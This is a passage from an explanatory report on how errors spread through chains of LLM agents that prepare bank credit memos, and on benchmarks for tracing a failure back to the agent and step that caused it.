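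At 3.2, the distributor passes the policy test. On the correct earnings it could owe no more than €350 million, so the loan takes it €50 million over the limit. Because the exception never appears, nobody has to justify or approve it, and the draft recommends the loan on standard terms.

| | With reported earnings | With adjusted earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings | €100 million | €125 million |
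| Debt to earnings | 4.0 | 3.2 |
| Interest cover | 3.3 | 4.2 |
| Debt compared with four peers | Highest of the five | Second lowest of the five |
| Internal rating | 6 | 5 |
| Policy limit of 3.5 | Exception | Pass |
| Recommendation | Lend €50 million less, or seek approval for the exception | Approve on standard terms |

The error could also reach the loan agreement. If the bank set a covenant at 3.75 to leave room above 3.2, and the agreement defined earnings as reported earnings, the distributor would be in breach on the day it signed.

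The finished memo is wrong but internally consistent. The ratios follow from the earnings, the rating fits the ratios, and the list of exceptions is empty, as it should be for a company at 3.2. A credit officer who recalculated every ratio would find no mistake. Searching the annual report for the €125 million wouldn't help either, because the figure is there. Moody's would class it as super-grounded. To find the error, someone has to compare the definition behind the figure with the bank's policy.

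*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), a report from Australia's Gradient Institute, describes an invented case with a similar cause. An agent that manages an electricity grid reports that a substation is "stable", meaning that it is out of immediate danger but can't yet carry a full load. The agent that writes public announcements takes "stable" to mean repaired and tells residents to use power normally. The surge in demand causes a second blackout. A memo chain can fail in the same way if the extraction agent uses "earnings" in a different sense from the credit policy.

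In another of their examples, a forecasting agent misreads 10.5K units on a chart as 105K, and other agents then order materials, rearrange the factory's schedule and book lorries for ten times the real demand. Reid and colleagues point out that a human colleague might question such a number, but an agent typically builds on it. A person is more likely to catch a tenfold error than the distributor's, though, because earnings of €125 million look plausible for a company that really earned €100 million.

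### Counting what a fault can reach

The blast radius of a fault is every later output that depends on the faulty step. In a single line of n steps, where each step uses the output of the one before, a fault at step i can reach the n − i later steps. If the fault is equally likely at any step, it can reach (n − 1)/2 later steps on average, which is 4.5 for a line of 10 steps and 39.5 for a line of 80.

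A longer line also has more places where a fault can start. If each step has a 1% chance of a fault, a 10-step run averages 0.1 faults and an 80-step run averages 0.8. Multiplying these by the average reach gives 0.45 affected outputs per run in the shorter line and 31.6 in the longer one, counting an output twice if two faults reach it. The longer line has eight times as many steps but about 70 times as many affected outputs, which supports Panchmatia's concern about long chains.

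However, blast radius doesn't measure harm. If the agent at the last step drops the word "not" from "we do not recommend this loan", its error has a blast radius of zero but reverses the memo's conclusion.

If each step is right with probability p, errors are independent and no later step corrects them, a run of n steps contains no errors with probability pⁿ. At p = 0.99, this is 0.90 for 10 steps and 0.45 for 80. To raise the 80-step figure to 0.90, a builder would need to cut the error rate from one step in 100 to about one in 760.

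*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) contains a similar result for agents that work on separate subtasks. If a single surviving error spoils the final result, a team of n agents is at most n times as likely to fail as one agent. A team of 80 agents, each with a 1% error rate, fails in 55% of runs, which is 55 times the rate for one agent and below the limit of 80 times.

### Why real chains depart from the formulas

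Most memo chains have branches. In the ten-stage chain described earlier, extraction is the second stage, so by the formula for a single line, a fault there can reach eight later stages. It can actually reach only seven, because the industry analysis doesn't use the earnings.

Other layouts make errors spread faster. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) treats an error like an infection that passes between connected agents. In its model, an error grows at first if βρ(A) > δ, where β is the rate at which agents pass the error on and δ is the rate at which they recover from it. ρ(A) is the largest eigenvalue of the table of connections and reflects how densely the agents are linked. The model's curves closely matched the spread observed in several layouts. Errors quickly reached nearly all the agents where a central hub relayed messages, and built up more slowly in decentralised groups.

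In a strictly one-way line of agents, ρ(A) is zero. An error can still pass from the first agent to the last, but it can't circulate and grow. A memo chain loses this protection when a reviewing agent sends a draft back to the agents that wrote it.

Many errors also don't change the decision. If the extraction agent had overstated the distributor's earnings by €10 million instead of €25 million, the debt ratio would have been 3.6 and the policy test would still have found the exception. The result changes only when the earnings figure reaches about €114 million. The pⁿ formula counts either overstatement as a failure.

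Later agents remove some errors, either by correcting a figure or by leaving it out. Suppose an error survives each handover with probability w. An error at the first step then affects an average of w + w² + w³ + … later outputs, which cannot exceed w/(1 − w). If w is 0.9, the average is at most nine, even in a line of 80 steps, where an error that no agent removed would affect 79.

That limit applies only if the error has to travel from agent to agent. If every agent reads the earnings from one shared table of standardised accounts, an error in that table reaches each agent directly, whatever its position in the chain. For the distributor's memo, the number of steps that read the table may matter more than the total number of steps.

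Finally, errors often aren't independent. Agents built on the same model tend to share its weaknesses, which Reid and colleagues call "monoculture collapse". In the extreme case, where all 80 steps succeed or fail together, the chance that every step is right is 0.99 instead of 0.45. But any failure then affects the whole memo, and the agents' agreement is falsely reassuring. Agents can also talk one another into an error. Reid and colleagues describe groups in which agents endorse a doubtful claim one after another until it looks like a consensus, although none of them was confident in it at first.

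### What happens when researchers compare designs

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four kinds of team: agents that worked independently, debated as equals, reported to an orchestrator, or reported to an orchestrator and also communicated directly with each other. They tested 260 combinations of model, design and task, and kept the tools, instructions and computing budget the same.

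Kim and colleagues' best-known figures are "error amplification" factors of 17.2 for independent agents and 4.4 for agents under an orchestrator. These factors estimate, from the text in the traces, how much extra work coordination failures cause, not how often teams give wrong answers. Kim and colleagues also compare the share of tasks that fail, which they find is about 1.1 to 1.3 times as high for teams as for single agents. On average, independent teams failed 63% of tasks and single agents 53%.

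*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* cites the factors of 17.2 and 4.4 alongside its own limit on failure rates, but the factors aren't comparable to the limit. The teams in the main experiment had at most four agents, so the limit for them would be four. Kim and colleagues also found that their amplification factor had no significant effect on success by itself once they accounted for other features of each system.

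The type of task made a much larger difference. In financial analysis, teams with an orchestrator succeeded on 63% of tasks, compared with 35% for a single agent, because separate agents could study filings, news and operations at the same time. In a planning game where each move depended on the one before, every team design did worse than a single agent, by 39% to 70%. A credit memo involves both research that agents can do in parallel and steps that depend on earlier ones.

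Teams whose agents checked one another's work made on average 23% fewer factual errors than single agents, and up to 31% fewer in finance, where figures are easier to verify. Kim and colleagues use the term "numerical drift" for errors above 5% that build up through rounding and unit conversion. The rate of drift fell from a baseline of 21–24% to 18% with an orchestrator, but rose to 26% when agents also exchanged messages directly.

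These results help in choosing a design, but they can't show how far a particular mistake travels, because the researchers didn't plant any errors.

### Planting a wrong figure in a financial report

Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, ran an experiment closely resembling the distributor's case. Four agents worked in sequence on questions about real company filings. A researcher agent extracted figures, an analyst agent calculated changes and ratios, a writer agent produced a report of 300 to 500 words, and a reviewer agent checked whether the text was consistent. Only the researcher had access to the source documents.

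After the researcher agent finished, the experimenters altered 346 figures in its output, changing amounts by 15–40% and percentages by 3–12 points. The distributor's error, €125 million instead of €100 million, would fall within the range for amounts. After each stage, they looked for the errors by having GPT-4o audit the output without the correct answers and by using a simple program to compare the figures with reference values.

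| Output examined | Errors flagged by GPT-4o | Errors flagged by the program |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher agent | 72.0% | 91.9% |
| Analyst agent | 60.4% | 73.1% |
| Writer agent | 53.2% | 65.0% |
| Reviewer agent | 50.9% | 67.1% |

In the final report, both methods missed the same 82 errors, or 23.7% of them. Singh and Pawar attribute the decline to the way a wrong figure changes form. In one example, Boeing's cost of sales appears as $71.2 billion instead of $63.1 billion. The analyst agent turns this into a growth rate, and the writer agent turns the growth rate into a sentence about cost pressure. A reader would have to work backwards from that sentence to find the original mistake.

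Some of the 82 errors may instead have dropped out of the text, leaving nothing for a detector to find. In a separate run with another model and no checks, 60.7% of the altered figures were still present at the end. The largest drop, from 92.2% to 65.9%, came when the writer agent condensed the analysis, presumably because it left many figures out. The distributor's earnings are less likely to be left out, since a memo has to discuss the debt ratio. Even if the draft omitted the figure, the rating would still depend on it.

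The experiment also shows that consistency scores can be misleading. A language model without access to the correct values rated the unchecked reports 4.16 out of 5 for consistency. When checks between stages had removed most of the wrong figures, the score was only 3.93, mainly because some removals left gaps. A bank that used such a score to choose between systems could pick the one that made more errors.

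Plausible dollar amounts were particularly hard to catch. Four other models examined the researcher agent's output, where the errors should have been easiest to see, and flagged 71% to 98% of the altered percentages but only 49% to 86% of the altered dollar amounts.

The exact rates may not apply to current systems. The agents in the main test ran on GPT-4o mini, which is far weaker than today's leading models, and they worked one after another. The distributor's error could also be harder to detect than the planted ones, because the annual report does include adjusted earnings of €125 million.

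### One agent's error or everyone's

*From Local Errors to System Failures* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares an error that reaches one agent with the same error in material that several agents share. The study used three Qwen models and six team designs to answer questions that require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. Each question went through the system once normally and once with an error planted in the input.

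Accuracy fell by about 2 to 4 percentage points on average when one agent received a factual error, and by 16 to 27 points when all the agents that used the shared input received it. The largest model was the most accurate without planted errors, but its teams' accuracy still fell by 21 to 33 points when the error was shared. The drop also depended on how the agents were organized. With one of the smaller models, accuracy fell from 38% to 8% when all the agents were connected to one another, but only from 34% to 28% when they worked in rounds of feedback.

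In the distributor's memo, only the extraction agent makes a mistake. But once the wrong earnings enter the standardised accounts, they become shared input for the ratios, the draft and the tables. The error then resembles the more damaging case in the experiment, although a drop in accuracy on Wikipedia questions can't be used to estimate what share of credit memos would be wrong.

Yu and colleagues also offer a way to refine the blast radius, which treats every dependent output as equally exposed. They measured how strongly each agent's output changed when its input contained an error, multiplied these responses along every path through the system, and added up the results. Their predictions ranked different conditions in much the same order as the measured effects, with a correlation of 0.84, compared with 0.47 for a method that ignored the connections between agents. A bank could use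 the same approach to find which agents pass errors on and which tend to dampen them.

### How far errors travel before anyone notices

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traced 95 failed runs back to the original error. The first visible symptom appeared a median of five recorded handovers after the error, with a range of two to eight. The system produced a wrong result in 72 runs and no answer in the other 23.

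In one set of these runs, invented facts surfaced after a median of five steps, and misread information after a median of 8.5. The distributor's error counts as misread information because the agent found a real figure but misunderstood it. The difference is only suggestive, since just ten cases involved misread information. The sample also excludes errors that other agents corrected and errors that nobody noticed, so it can't show how far a mistake typically spreads.

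Automated measurements can overstate how far an error spreads. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) re-examined an experiment in which three agents planned a trip and one had instructions to use the wrong destination. When another agent reported this mistake, the model that scored the outputs counted the report as a new error. In a credit memo, a scoring model could likewise count the sentence "adjusted earnings are €125 million, but policy requires the reported figure" as an error because it contains the wrong number, even though the bank would want the memo to point out the problem.

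A more direct test would use a copy of the bank's own system. For their factory example, Reid and colleagues propose planting the misread figure, adding up the cost of the orders that follow, and timing how long a manager takes to trace the source. For the distributor, the bank could compare the two finished memos and find that a €25 million error in earnings had hidden €50 million of lending above the limit. No published experiment appears to have done this with a complete credit memo.

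### One fault in many memos

So far the error has stayed within one memo. If the extraction agent chose the adjusted figure by chance, the next borrower's memo may be fine. But if the agent is instructed to take earnings from the summary at the front of the annual report, where many companies print the adjusted figure, it will make the same mistake for all of those companies.

A bank can expect the same average number of wrong memos whether errors are independent or share a cause, but errors that share a cause occur together. Suppose it prepares 1,000 memos a year, each with a 1% chance of containing the wrong earnings. If the errors are independent, about 10 memos will be wrong each year, and rarely more than 20. If they all depend on one fault that has a 1% chance of occurring each year, there will usually be no wrong memos, but in about one year out of 100 all 1,000 will be wrong. The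 average is 10 a year in both cases. Real systems fall somewhere in between, since a faulty instruction affects only some types of borrower.

Shared faults tend to skew memos in the same direction. Random misreadings make some companies look stronger and others weaker, so they partly cancel out across the loan book. But adjusted earnings are usually higher than reported earnings, so mistakenly using the adjusted figure would make many borrowers look safer than they are. The bank would record fewer policy exceptions, and managers might take that as a sign of better lending.

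The peer comparison could also fail to reveal the error. If the same agent extracts figures from the peers' accounts, it will use adjusted earnings for them too. The distributor may then rank roughly where it should among its peers, even though every ratio in the comparison is too low.

IBM Promontory's *Beyond the Black Box*, a consultancy's paper on AI risk in banks, warns that small systemic errors can add up to significant harm where volumes are too high for people to review everything. It also singles out orchestrators, because a fault in one can affect many later actions. If the orchestrator in a memo system always passed on the summary page but left out the notes to the accounts, every later agent would lack those notes for every borrower.

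IBM Promontory recommends that people check a random sample of routine decisions, even when nothing has triggered an alarm. This works well against common faults. If a fault affects 40% of memos, a random sample of ten has a 99.4% chance of including at least one affected memo. The chance falls below 10% for random slips that affect 1% of memos. Reviewers would still have to compare the earnings with the bank's definition, because a memo with this error looks sound in every other respect.

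Once the bank finds a shared fault, it can correct the instruction in one place, but it also has to find the memos already written using the faulty version. It can do so only if it recorded which version of the instructions produced each memo. Some of the loans in those memos may already have been paid out on terms the bank would not have offered had it known the correct earnings.

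## Experiments in tracing a failure to the step that caused it

Once a bank knows that a memo is wrong, someone has to find out which step caused the error. They can read a trace like the one Moody's keeps, but going through dozens of steps takes time. Researchers have therefore tested whether a language model can read the trace and identify the agent and step responsible. Their tests use general tasks, such as looking up facts on the web, fixing software and planning trips, rather than credit memos.

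### 184 failures labelled by hand

Many of these studies build on Who&When, a collection of logs from 184 failed runs of 127 systems. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) compiled it for *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*. In 126 of the runs, a program called CaptainAgent had assembled a new team of agents for each question, and those logs have at most ten steps. The other 58 logs come from Magentic-One, a system with a fixed, human-designed team of five agents, and the longest has 130 steps.

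Three experts read the logs and recorded which agent was responsible, at which step it went wrong and why. This took 84 hours, or about 27 minutes per log. Some of the evidence was outside the logs. For example, if an agent had searched the web and found nothing, the expert had to visit the same pages to see whether the answer was there. Each expert was unsure about 15% to 30% of the logs they labelled. They discussed the doubtful cases until all three agreed, and then checked one another's work.

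The label is supposed to mark the decisive error, which Zhang, Yin and colleagues define as a mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. If there are several, the earliest counts. But the experts had written instructions to choose the agent that made the most serious mistake, which isn't always the agent that made the earliest one.

Experts could disagree about which agent caused the error in the chemicals distributor's memo. The extraction agent took adjusted instead of reported earnings, and the next agent dropped the word "adjusted". One expert might blame the first agent for choosing the wrong figure. Another might blame the second, because the figure was still usable until that agent removed the only warning.

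### Three ways to question a model

Zhang, Yin and colleagues tried three methods, mainly with GPT-4o. In the first, the model reads the whole log at once and names an agent and a step as the source of the failure. In the second, it reads the log one step at a time and stops at the first step in which it finds an error. The third is a binary search, in which the model decides which half of the log contains the mistake and repeats this on the chosen half until one step remains.

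| Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| One step at a time | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Binary search | 40.5% | 13.6% |
| Random choice | 20.6% | 11.6% |

These figures average the results for short and long logs, with and without the correct answer to the original question. The best results, 53.5% for identifying the agent and 14.2% for identifying the step, come from different methods. The best step result is less than three percentage points above random choice. Zhang, Yin and colleagues suggest that a model needs an overview of the run to identify the agent, but loses track of individual steps when it reads a long log all at once.

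Knowing the correct answer usually helped. On short logs, the step-by-step method found the step that caused the failure 25.5% of the time with the answer and 15.3% without it. An investigator at a bank may not have the correct answer, because a default doesn't show what the memo should have contained.

A method that names the wrong step can still narrow the search. On the long logs, the method that reads the whole log at once gave an answer within five steps of the right one in 43% of cases, where an investigator would have to read only 11 steps to find it. The methods were also more reliable across many failures than on any single one. All three correctly identified the Magentic-One agent that caused the most failures. A bank could similarly use them to look for a fault that affects many memos, even if it couldn't trust their answer for a single memo.

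### Newer models on the same logs

In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) repeated the test in October with much stronger models. They report that the short logs average 9 steps and the long ones 29.

| Model | Right agent, short logs | Right step, short logs | Right agent, long logs | Right step, long logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
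| Claude Opus 5 | 66.7% | 50.8% | 82.1% | 35.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.9% | 46.0% | 78.6% | 39.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57.1% | 42.9% | 67.9% | 28.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 50.8% | 57.1% | 25.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.1% | 52.4% | 67.9% | 35.7% |

Accuracy has improved greatly since 2025. In the original tests, GPT-4o found the right step in at most 25.5% of the short logs, and OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, found it in 13.8% of the long ones. The prompts and test sets were not identical, but chance is unlikely to explain a difference this large on the short logs.

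The ranking of the models is much less certain. The percentages fit test sets of 63 short and 28 long logs, about half of each group. If so, Claude Opus 5 found the right step in 10 of the 28 long logs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7, a difference of three logs. Claude Opus 5's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 21% to 54%.

The results also can't show how much harder a long log is to read, because the short and long logs come from different kinds of teams. For the short logs, a program built a separate team for each question, while the long ones all come from one fixed team, Magentic-One. Claude Opus 5 was better at naming the agent at fault in the long logs, perhaps because Magentic-One's web-browsing agent caused more of those failures than any other agent.

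*Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) gives the average length of the long logs as 52 turns, not 29. One reason for the difference may be that a log can record several entries for one model call, for example when Magentic-One reasons about which agent should act next and then selects it. A bank that compares its own chain with these results would have to count steps the same way.

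Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, calculated how often someone could identify the step that caused a failure by a simple guess, without reading the logs. Always naming the first step is right for 16% of the short Who&When logs, and always naming the last step is right for 12% of the long ones. In 2025, GPT-4o did worse than the last-step guess on the long logs with all three methods, and o1's best result was only slightly better. The newer models do far better than either guess, so they must be using information in the logs.

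Zheng and colleagues also tested whether seven small open models held information that their answers left out. They trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to pick the faulty step from a model's internal activity. With a Qwen model of 7 billion parameters, the probe found the faulty step in 48% of the short logs, while the model's answers identified it in 14% with the best prompt. Adjusting the model to link the relevant parts to its output raised the accuracy of its answers to 30%.

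Some of the probe's accuracy may come from learning where in a log mistakes usually occur. To use a probe, a bank would need labelled failures to train it on and access to the model's internals, which providers of commercial models don't normally give.

### The value of recording inputs

Who&When logs contain what each agent produced but not everything it received, which makes some failures impossible to judge. As *CoLFA* (2026) points out, whether a step was wrong depends on its instructions and inputs, which may be in other agents' records. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined the logs and concluded that developers couldn't reliably trace at least 21% of the failures from outputs alone.

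TraceElephant is a new collection of 220 failures from CaptainAgent, Magentic-One and SWE-Agent, a system that fixes software. For each step, it contains the full input, the output and any exchange with a tool. It also gives background on the run, such as the agents' instructions and the system's design.

The most successful method for reading these traces used an agent that could look through the outputs of all the steps and then open any step to see its input. Running on GPT-4o, it identified the right agent in 65.9% of failures and the right step in 30.3%. Chen and colleagues then removed parts of the trace.

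| What the agent could read | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Full trace | 66% | 30% |
| No background on the run | 57% | 23% |
| No inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Neither | 54% | 17% |

Removing the inputs reduced accuracy in identifying the step that caused the failure by 11 percentage points, more than a third of the original accuracy. This gives banks a reason to record each agent's inputs as well as its outputs.

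The gain from full traces is more convincing than a comparison between two collections, because the failures, the method and the model stayed the same. The absolute scores are less informative, because GPT-4o is now an old model and Chen and colleagues gave it the correct answer or the software test results. Without this information, step accuracy on full traces fell from 30.3% to 26.1%.

Early mistakes in Magentic-One's traces were harder to find than later ones. Accuracy was 8% for errors in the first third of a run, 19% in the middle third and 52% in the last. A bad early plan may cause no visible trouble until much later, whereas a late error often leaves an obvious contradiction nearby. The other two systems showed no such pattern. If a memo chain behaves like Magentic-One, errors in extracting the accounts would be among the hardest to trace, because extraction comes early.

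### Running the steps again

An investigator can test a suspected step by correcting its output and running the chain again from there, which is called replay. For the distributor, the investigator would replace €125 million with €100 million in the extraction agent's output and rerun only the later stages. If the debt ratio rises to 4.0 and the policy exception appears, the wrong earnings figure was enough to hide the exception.

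Chen and colleagues automated a short version of this test. A model first proposes up to three suspect steps and describes what each should have produced. The software reruns the task up to the suspect step, changes the input to steer the agent away from the mistake, and lets the agent run for the next three steps. It then compares those steps with the expected output and checks for signs of the original fault.

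Replay raised step accuracy from 30.3% to 33.3%, which is about six more of the 220 failures traced to the correct step. Agent accuracy barely changed, rising from 65.9% to 66.7%. When the model didn't have the correct answer to the task, step accuracy rose by only 1.5 points.

The gain may be small partly because the software repeated so little of the run. Chen and colleagues stopped after three steps because longer replays picked up more random variation, and because many failures came from flaws in the system's design that one correction might not overcome. Their test can therefore show that a correction improves the next few steps, but not that the whole task would have succeeded.

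Three steps would often be too few for a memo, because in the ten-stage chain described earlier, the policy test comes six stages after the accounts are extracted, and each stage may contain several steps. A bank would want to continue at least as far as that test. The stages that run on ordinary code, such as the ratio calculations, would give the same result every time for the same input.

The stages that use language models can give different results when rerun on the same input, so the bank should also repeat the run several times without correcting the earnings figure. If the exception appears in all ten corrected runs and in none of ten uncorrected ones, that is strong evidence that the original earnings figure caused the memo to omit it. If the exception also appears in four of the uncorrected runs, something else in the chain is unstable.

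*Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) treats such a rerun as necessary. But replay can't always single out one step. Correcting the earnings either at extraction or in the standardised accounts would fix the distributor's memo. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that several steps in a failed run may pass this kind of test. The investigator then needs a rule for choosing between them.

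### Which step is responsible?

The studies use different rules, and the difference matters most in a chain with checks. Suppose the bank adds an agent that checks, after the accounts are standardised, whether every figure fits the definition in the credit policy. The agent checks earnings of €125 million, fails to detect that the figure is adjusted, and lets it through.

| Collection | Rule | Step responsible for the distributor's memo |
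|---|---|---|
| Who&When | Earliest mistake whose correction would have prevented the failure | Extraction |
| TraceElephant | Earliest point at which failure became inevitable | The check |
| LongRCA Bench | Earliest step that introduced a decisive error nobody repaired | Extraction, or the instruction if it asked for adjusted earnings |

Under TraceElephant's rule, the chain could still recover from the extraction agent's mistake because another agent was explicitly assigned to catch it. Failure became inevitable only when that agent missed the mistake. Without that check, the same rule would trace the failure to an earlier step.

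The third rule comes from *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a collection of much longer failures. Under this rule, a step isn't at fault for only passing an error on or failing to notice it, but the cause can be an instruction that one agent gives another. If the orchestrator told the extraction agent to use adjusted earnings, and it did, the instruction is the cause.

Suppose 20 memos went wrong in a year in the way the distributor's did. The bank would attribute all 20 failures to the extraction agent under the Who&When rule, and all 20 to the check under TraceElephant's. Someone who saw only the first report might correct the extraction agent's instructions and never learn that the check doesn't work, while someone who saw only the second might improve the check and leave the extraction agent making the same mistake.

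TraceElephant's reasoning is also awkward to extend to people, because it would make the credit officer responsible for every mistake that reached them, including one that left the memo perfectly consistent. The officer is there to challenge the memo, and the bank can still correct an error until the officer approves the loan. Chen and colleagues apply their rule only to parts of the software, but a bank that adopted it would have to decide how far to extend it.

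A bank can record both where an error entered and which checks let it through, rather than blaming a single step. *ASCon* (2026) likewise defines the task as finding all the faulty agents and their faulty steps. *DCFA* (2026) defends the search for one decisive error, arguing that it shows developers where a repair would do most good, and contrasts it with TRAIL, an earlier collection that marks every error. According to Naagarajan and Streif, 81% of TRAIL's traces contain more than one error, with an average of four.

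People find it hard to agree on which agent and step caused a failure, even when they use the same rule. Before discussion, the three experts who labelled TraceElephant had an agreement score of 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For LongRCA Bench, Zhang, Feng and colleagues compared 310 pairs of step labels, each pair made by two different people. The labels matched in 40% of the pairs and were more than 20 steps apart in 38%. Experts settled the disagreements before the collection was final and removed 60 of the 1,200 runs they reviewed, many of them presumably because they were too ambiguous.

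A model that names a different step from the official answer may have missed the mistake, or it may have picked a step that some of the human labellers would have defended. The benchmarks also use different rules, so scores of 30% on TraceElephant and 36% on Who&When can't be compared directly.

### Do longer traces make the search harder?

Panchmatia argued for limiting steps at DBS because failures become harder to trace as a chain grows. The experiments mostly support this claim, although none tests it cleanly.

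Zhang, Yin and colleagues divided the Magentic-One logs into five groups by length, from 5–17 steps to 93–130. All three of their methods did worse as the logs got longer, and in the longest group their accuracy at identifying the step that caused the failure was close to zero. But there were only 58 logs, an average of about a dozen per group.

LongRCA Bench is a much larger dataset, with 1,140 failed runs averaging 156 recorded steps. Half of the decisive errors occurred at least 48 steps before the end. Zhang, Feng and colleagues tested five existing methods with the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The methods found the right step in 30% to 36% of the Who&When logs, but in only 3% to 13% of the LongRCA Bench runs, which are longer.

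In LongRCA Bench, every method also did worse in each of the longer groups than in the group with the shortest runs. But the best method improved from 18.6% in the second-longest group to 23.6% in the longest, and accuracy didn't consistently fall as the error got further from the end of the run. The groups also contained different mixes of tasks, and Zhang, Feng and colleagues warn against treating length as the cause.

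Some of the decline comes from the measure itself, because a random guess has a one in ten chance of being right in a log of ten steps and a one in 150 chance in a log of 150. None of these studies isolated the effect of length, which would require giving the same task to shorter and longer versions of the same chain, planting the same error in each, and comparing how often an investigator found it.

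Better methods have recovered part of the loss. *FALAT* (2026) describes one that follows the links between decisions, tool results and messages back towards the source of an error. At its best, it found the right step in 46% of the short Who&When logs and 29% of the long ones, and came within five steps in 53% of the long ones. But it was the weakest method in the LongRCA test, at 2.8%. The two tests used different models, and the method reached 14% with GPT-5.6 Sol on a sample of 200 LongRCA runs. Even so, a good score on Who&When does not guarantee a good score on longer traces.

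Zhang, Feng and colleagues propose a method called RCTA. It summarises the trace in segments, uses the summaries to pick out suspicious steps, then rereads the original text of those steps. If the trace contains the instructions an agent received, the model also reads those to decide whether the agent introduced the error or inherited it. In the distributor's case, this would help to show whether the extraction agent chose the wrong earnings itself or followed a bad instruction.

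RCTA found the right step in 24.1% of the 1,140 runs, compared with 13.2% for the best of the older methods. The choice of method mattered more than the choice of model. On the 200-run sample, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 17% when it read the whole trace at once and 30% with RCTA. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 7.5% on its own and 27% with RCTA. RCTA found the right agent in 51% of all runs, but always choosing the agent most often at fault for each type of task would have been right in 40%.

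### Failures without a faulty step

Some failures can't be traced to a single step. Naagarajan and Streif studied 596 failed runs in which agents dealt with simulated airline and retail customers. They replayed each run to look for an action that had made the customer's goal impossible to reach. They found such an action in only 66 runs (11%). In the others, the agent had stopped while success was still possible.

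By convention, such a run is labeled at the point where the agent gave up, which is usually near the end. A method can therefore score well without analyzing the failure. Always naming the last step was right for 96% of one group of retail failures. The share of failures with a real turning point ranged from 0% for one model on airline tasks to 87% for another on telecoms tasks, so the 11% can't be used as an estimate for memo chains.

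A memo can also fail because no agent took a necessary step. If no agent opened the notes to the packaging company's accounts, every step in the trace might be correct, and the memo would still miss the sold division. Asking which stage should have read the notes would be more useful than searching for a wrong step.

The other difficulty is that every log in these collections comes from a run already known to have failed. Someone reading a credit memo doesn't know whether the run behind it failed, and the distributor's memo looks sound. A tracing tool wouldn't necessarily reveal the problem, because it may blame an agent whatever the log contains. When Zhang, Yin and colleagues gave GPT-4o a whole log, their prompt told it to choose an agent even if none had made an obvious mistake.

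Naagarajan and Streif also tested ways to detect failed runs. A language model asked to judge the runs labeled 99% of them failures. A detector based on the agent's internal activity did better, but it had a false alarm rate of 10%. If one run in 100 failed, 1,000 runs would produce about 105 alarms, and only about 6 of those would be real failures. They recommend using such a detector to decide which runs people should review first.

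Many errors in credit memos involve figures, which can make them easier to trace than errors in most of these tasks. If every figure links to the one it came from, an investigator can find where the distributor's memo went wrong without asking a model to guess. The investigator follows the debt ratio of 3.2 to earnings of €125 million in the standardised accounts, then to the extraction agent's output, and finally to the page of the annual report where "adjusted" appears next to the number. This takes three lookups, however long the trace is.

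## A loan decision recorded in four databases: what an auditor needs

An auditor can trace a figure back to its source page in a few lookups if each agent's record points to the one before it. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) describes a lender whose records lack these links. The example concerns a home loan, not a corporate credit memo, and comes from a catalogue of 193 security threats compiled with the help of generative AI. It is invented, so it illustrates what could go wrong but not how often it does. No agent in the example makes an obvious mistake and each keeps a full log, but a government examiner can't reconstruct the decision with confidence.

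### Four agents, four logs

John Smith asks to borrow $340,000 to buy a house. One agent assesses his credit history, using scores from three credit bureaus. Another confirms his job with his employer and works out his income from tax forms and payslips. A third values the house from nearby sales and an outside appraisal. The underwriting agent combines their reports and approves the loan, on condition that Smith has mortgage insurance and still has his job when the lender pays out.

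| Agent | Main findings | Result | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | Average credit score of 738; debt-to-income ratio of 32% on stated income | Go on to income | 0.89 |
| Income | Verified income of $118,000; debt-to-income ratio of 35.3% | Go on to property | 0.92 |
| Property | House worth $398,000, so the loan is 85.4% of its value | Go on to underwriting | 0.85 |
| Underwriting | Credit score, debt-to-income ratio and loan size all within policy | Approve with conditions | 0.87 |

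The debt-to-income ratio is the share of gross monthly income that goes on housing costs and debt payments. The limit in this example is 43%.

Each agent writes to a separate database with its own layout. An entry includes the agent's findings, its reasoning, a confidence score and the policies it tested. All four entries carry the same application number, so the lender can find and compare them. The underwriting entry also summarises the three earlier reports. But no entry identifies which earlier results a finding depended on.

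### What the examiner cannot establish

Six months later, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US regulator, selects Smith's loan as one of 500 in a fair-lending examination. The examiner wants to know why the lender approved it, and whether characteristics such as race, religion or gender affected the decision.

The rise in the debt-to-income ratio from 32% to 35.3% has at least two possible explanations. Smith's monthly payments come to $3,467, which is 35.3% of his verified income. If the credit agent used the same payments, a ratio of 32% means he claimed to earn about $130,000, or $12,000 more than the lender could verify. But the ratio would also have been 32% if he stated his income correctly and the agent missed about $320 of monthly payments. The examiner needs to know whether to look into the applicant or the software, but the credit agent's database has a column for the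 ratio and none for the income or payments used to calculate it. Unless the agent happened to mention those figures in its reasoning, the examiner can't tell which explanation is right.

It is also unclear whether the underwriting agent took the increase into account. It compared 35.3% with the limit of 43% and recorded a pass, which it would have done whether or not it noticed the earlier figure.

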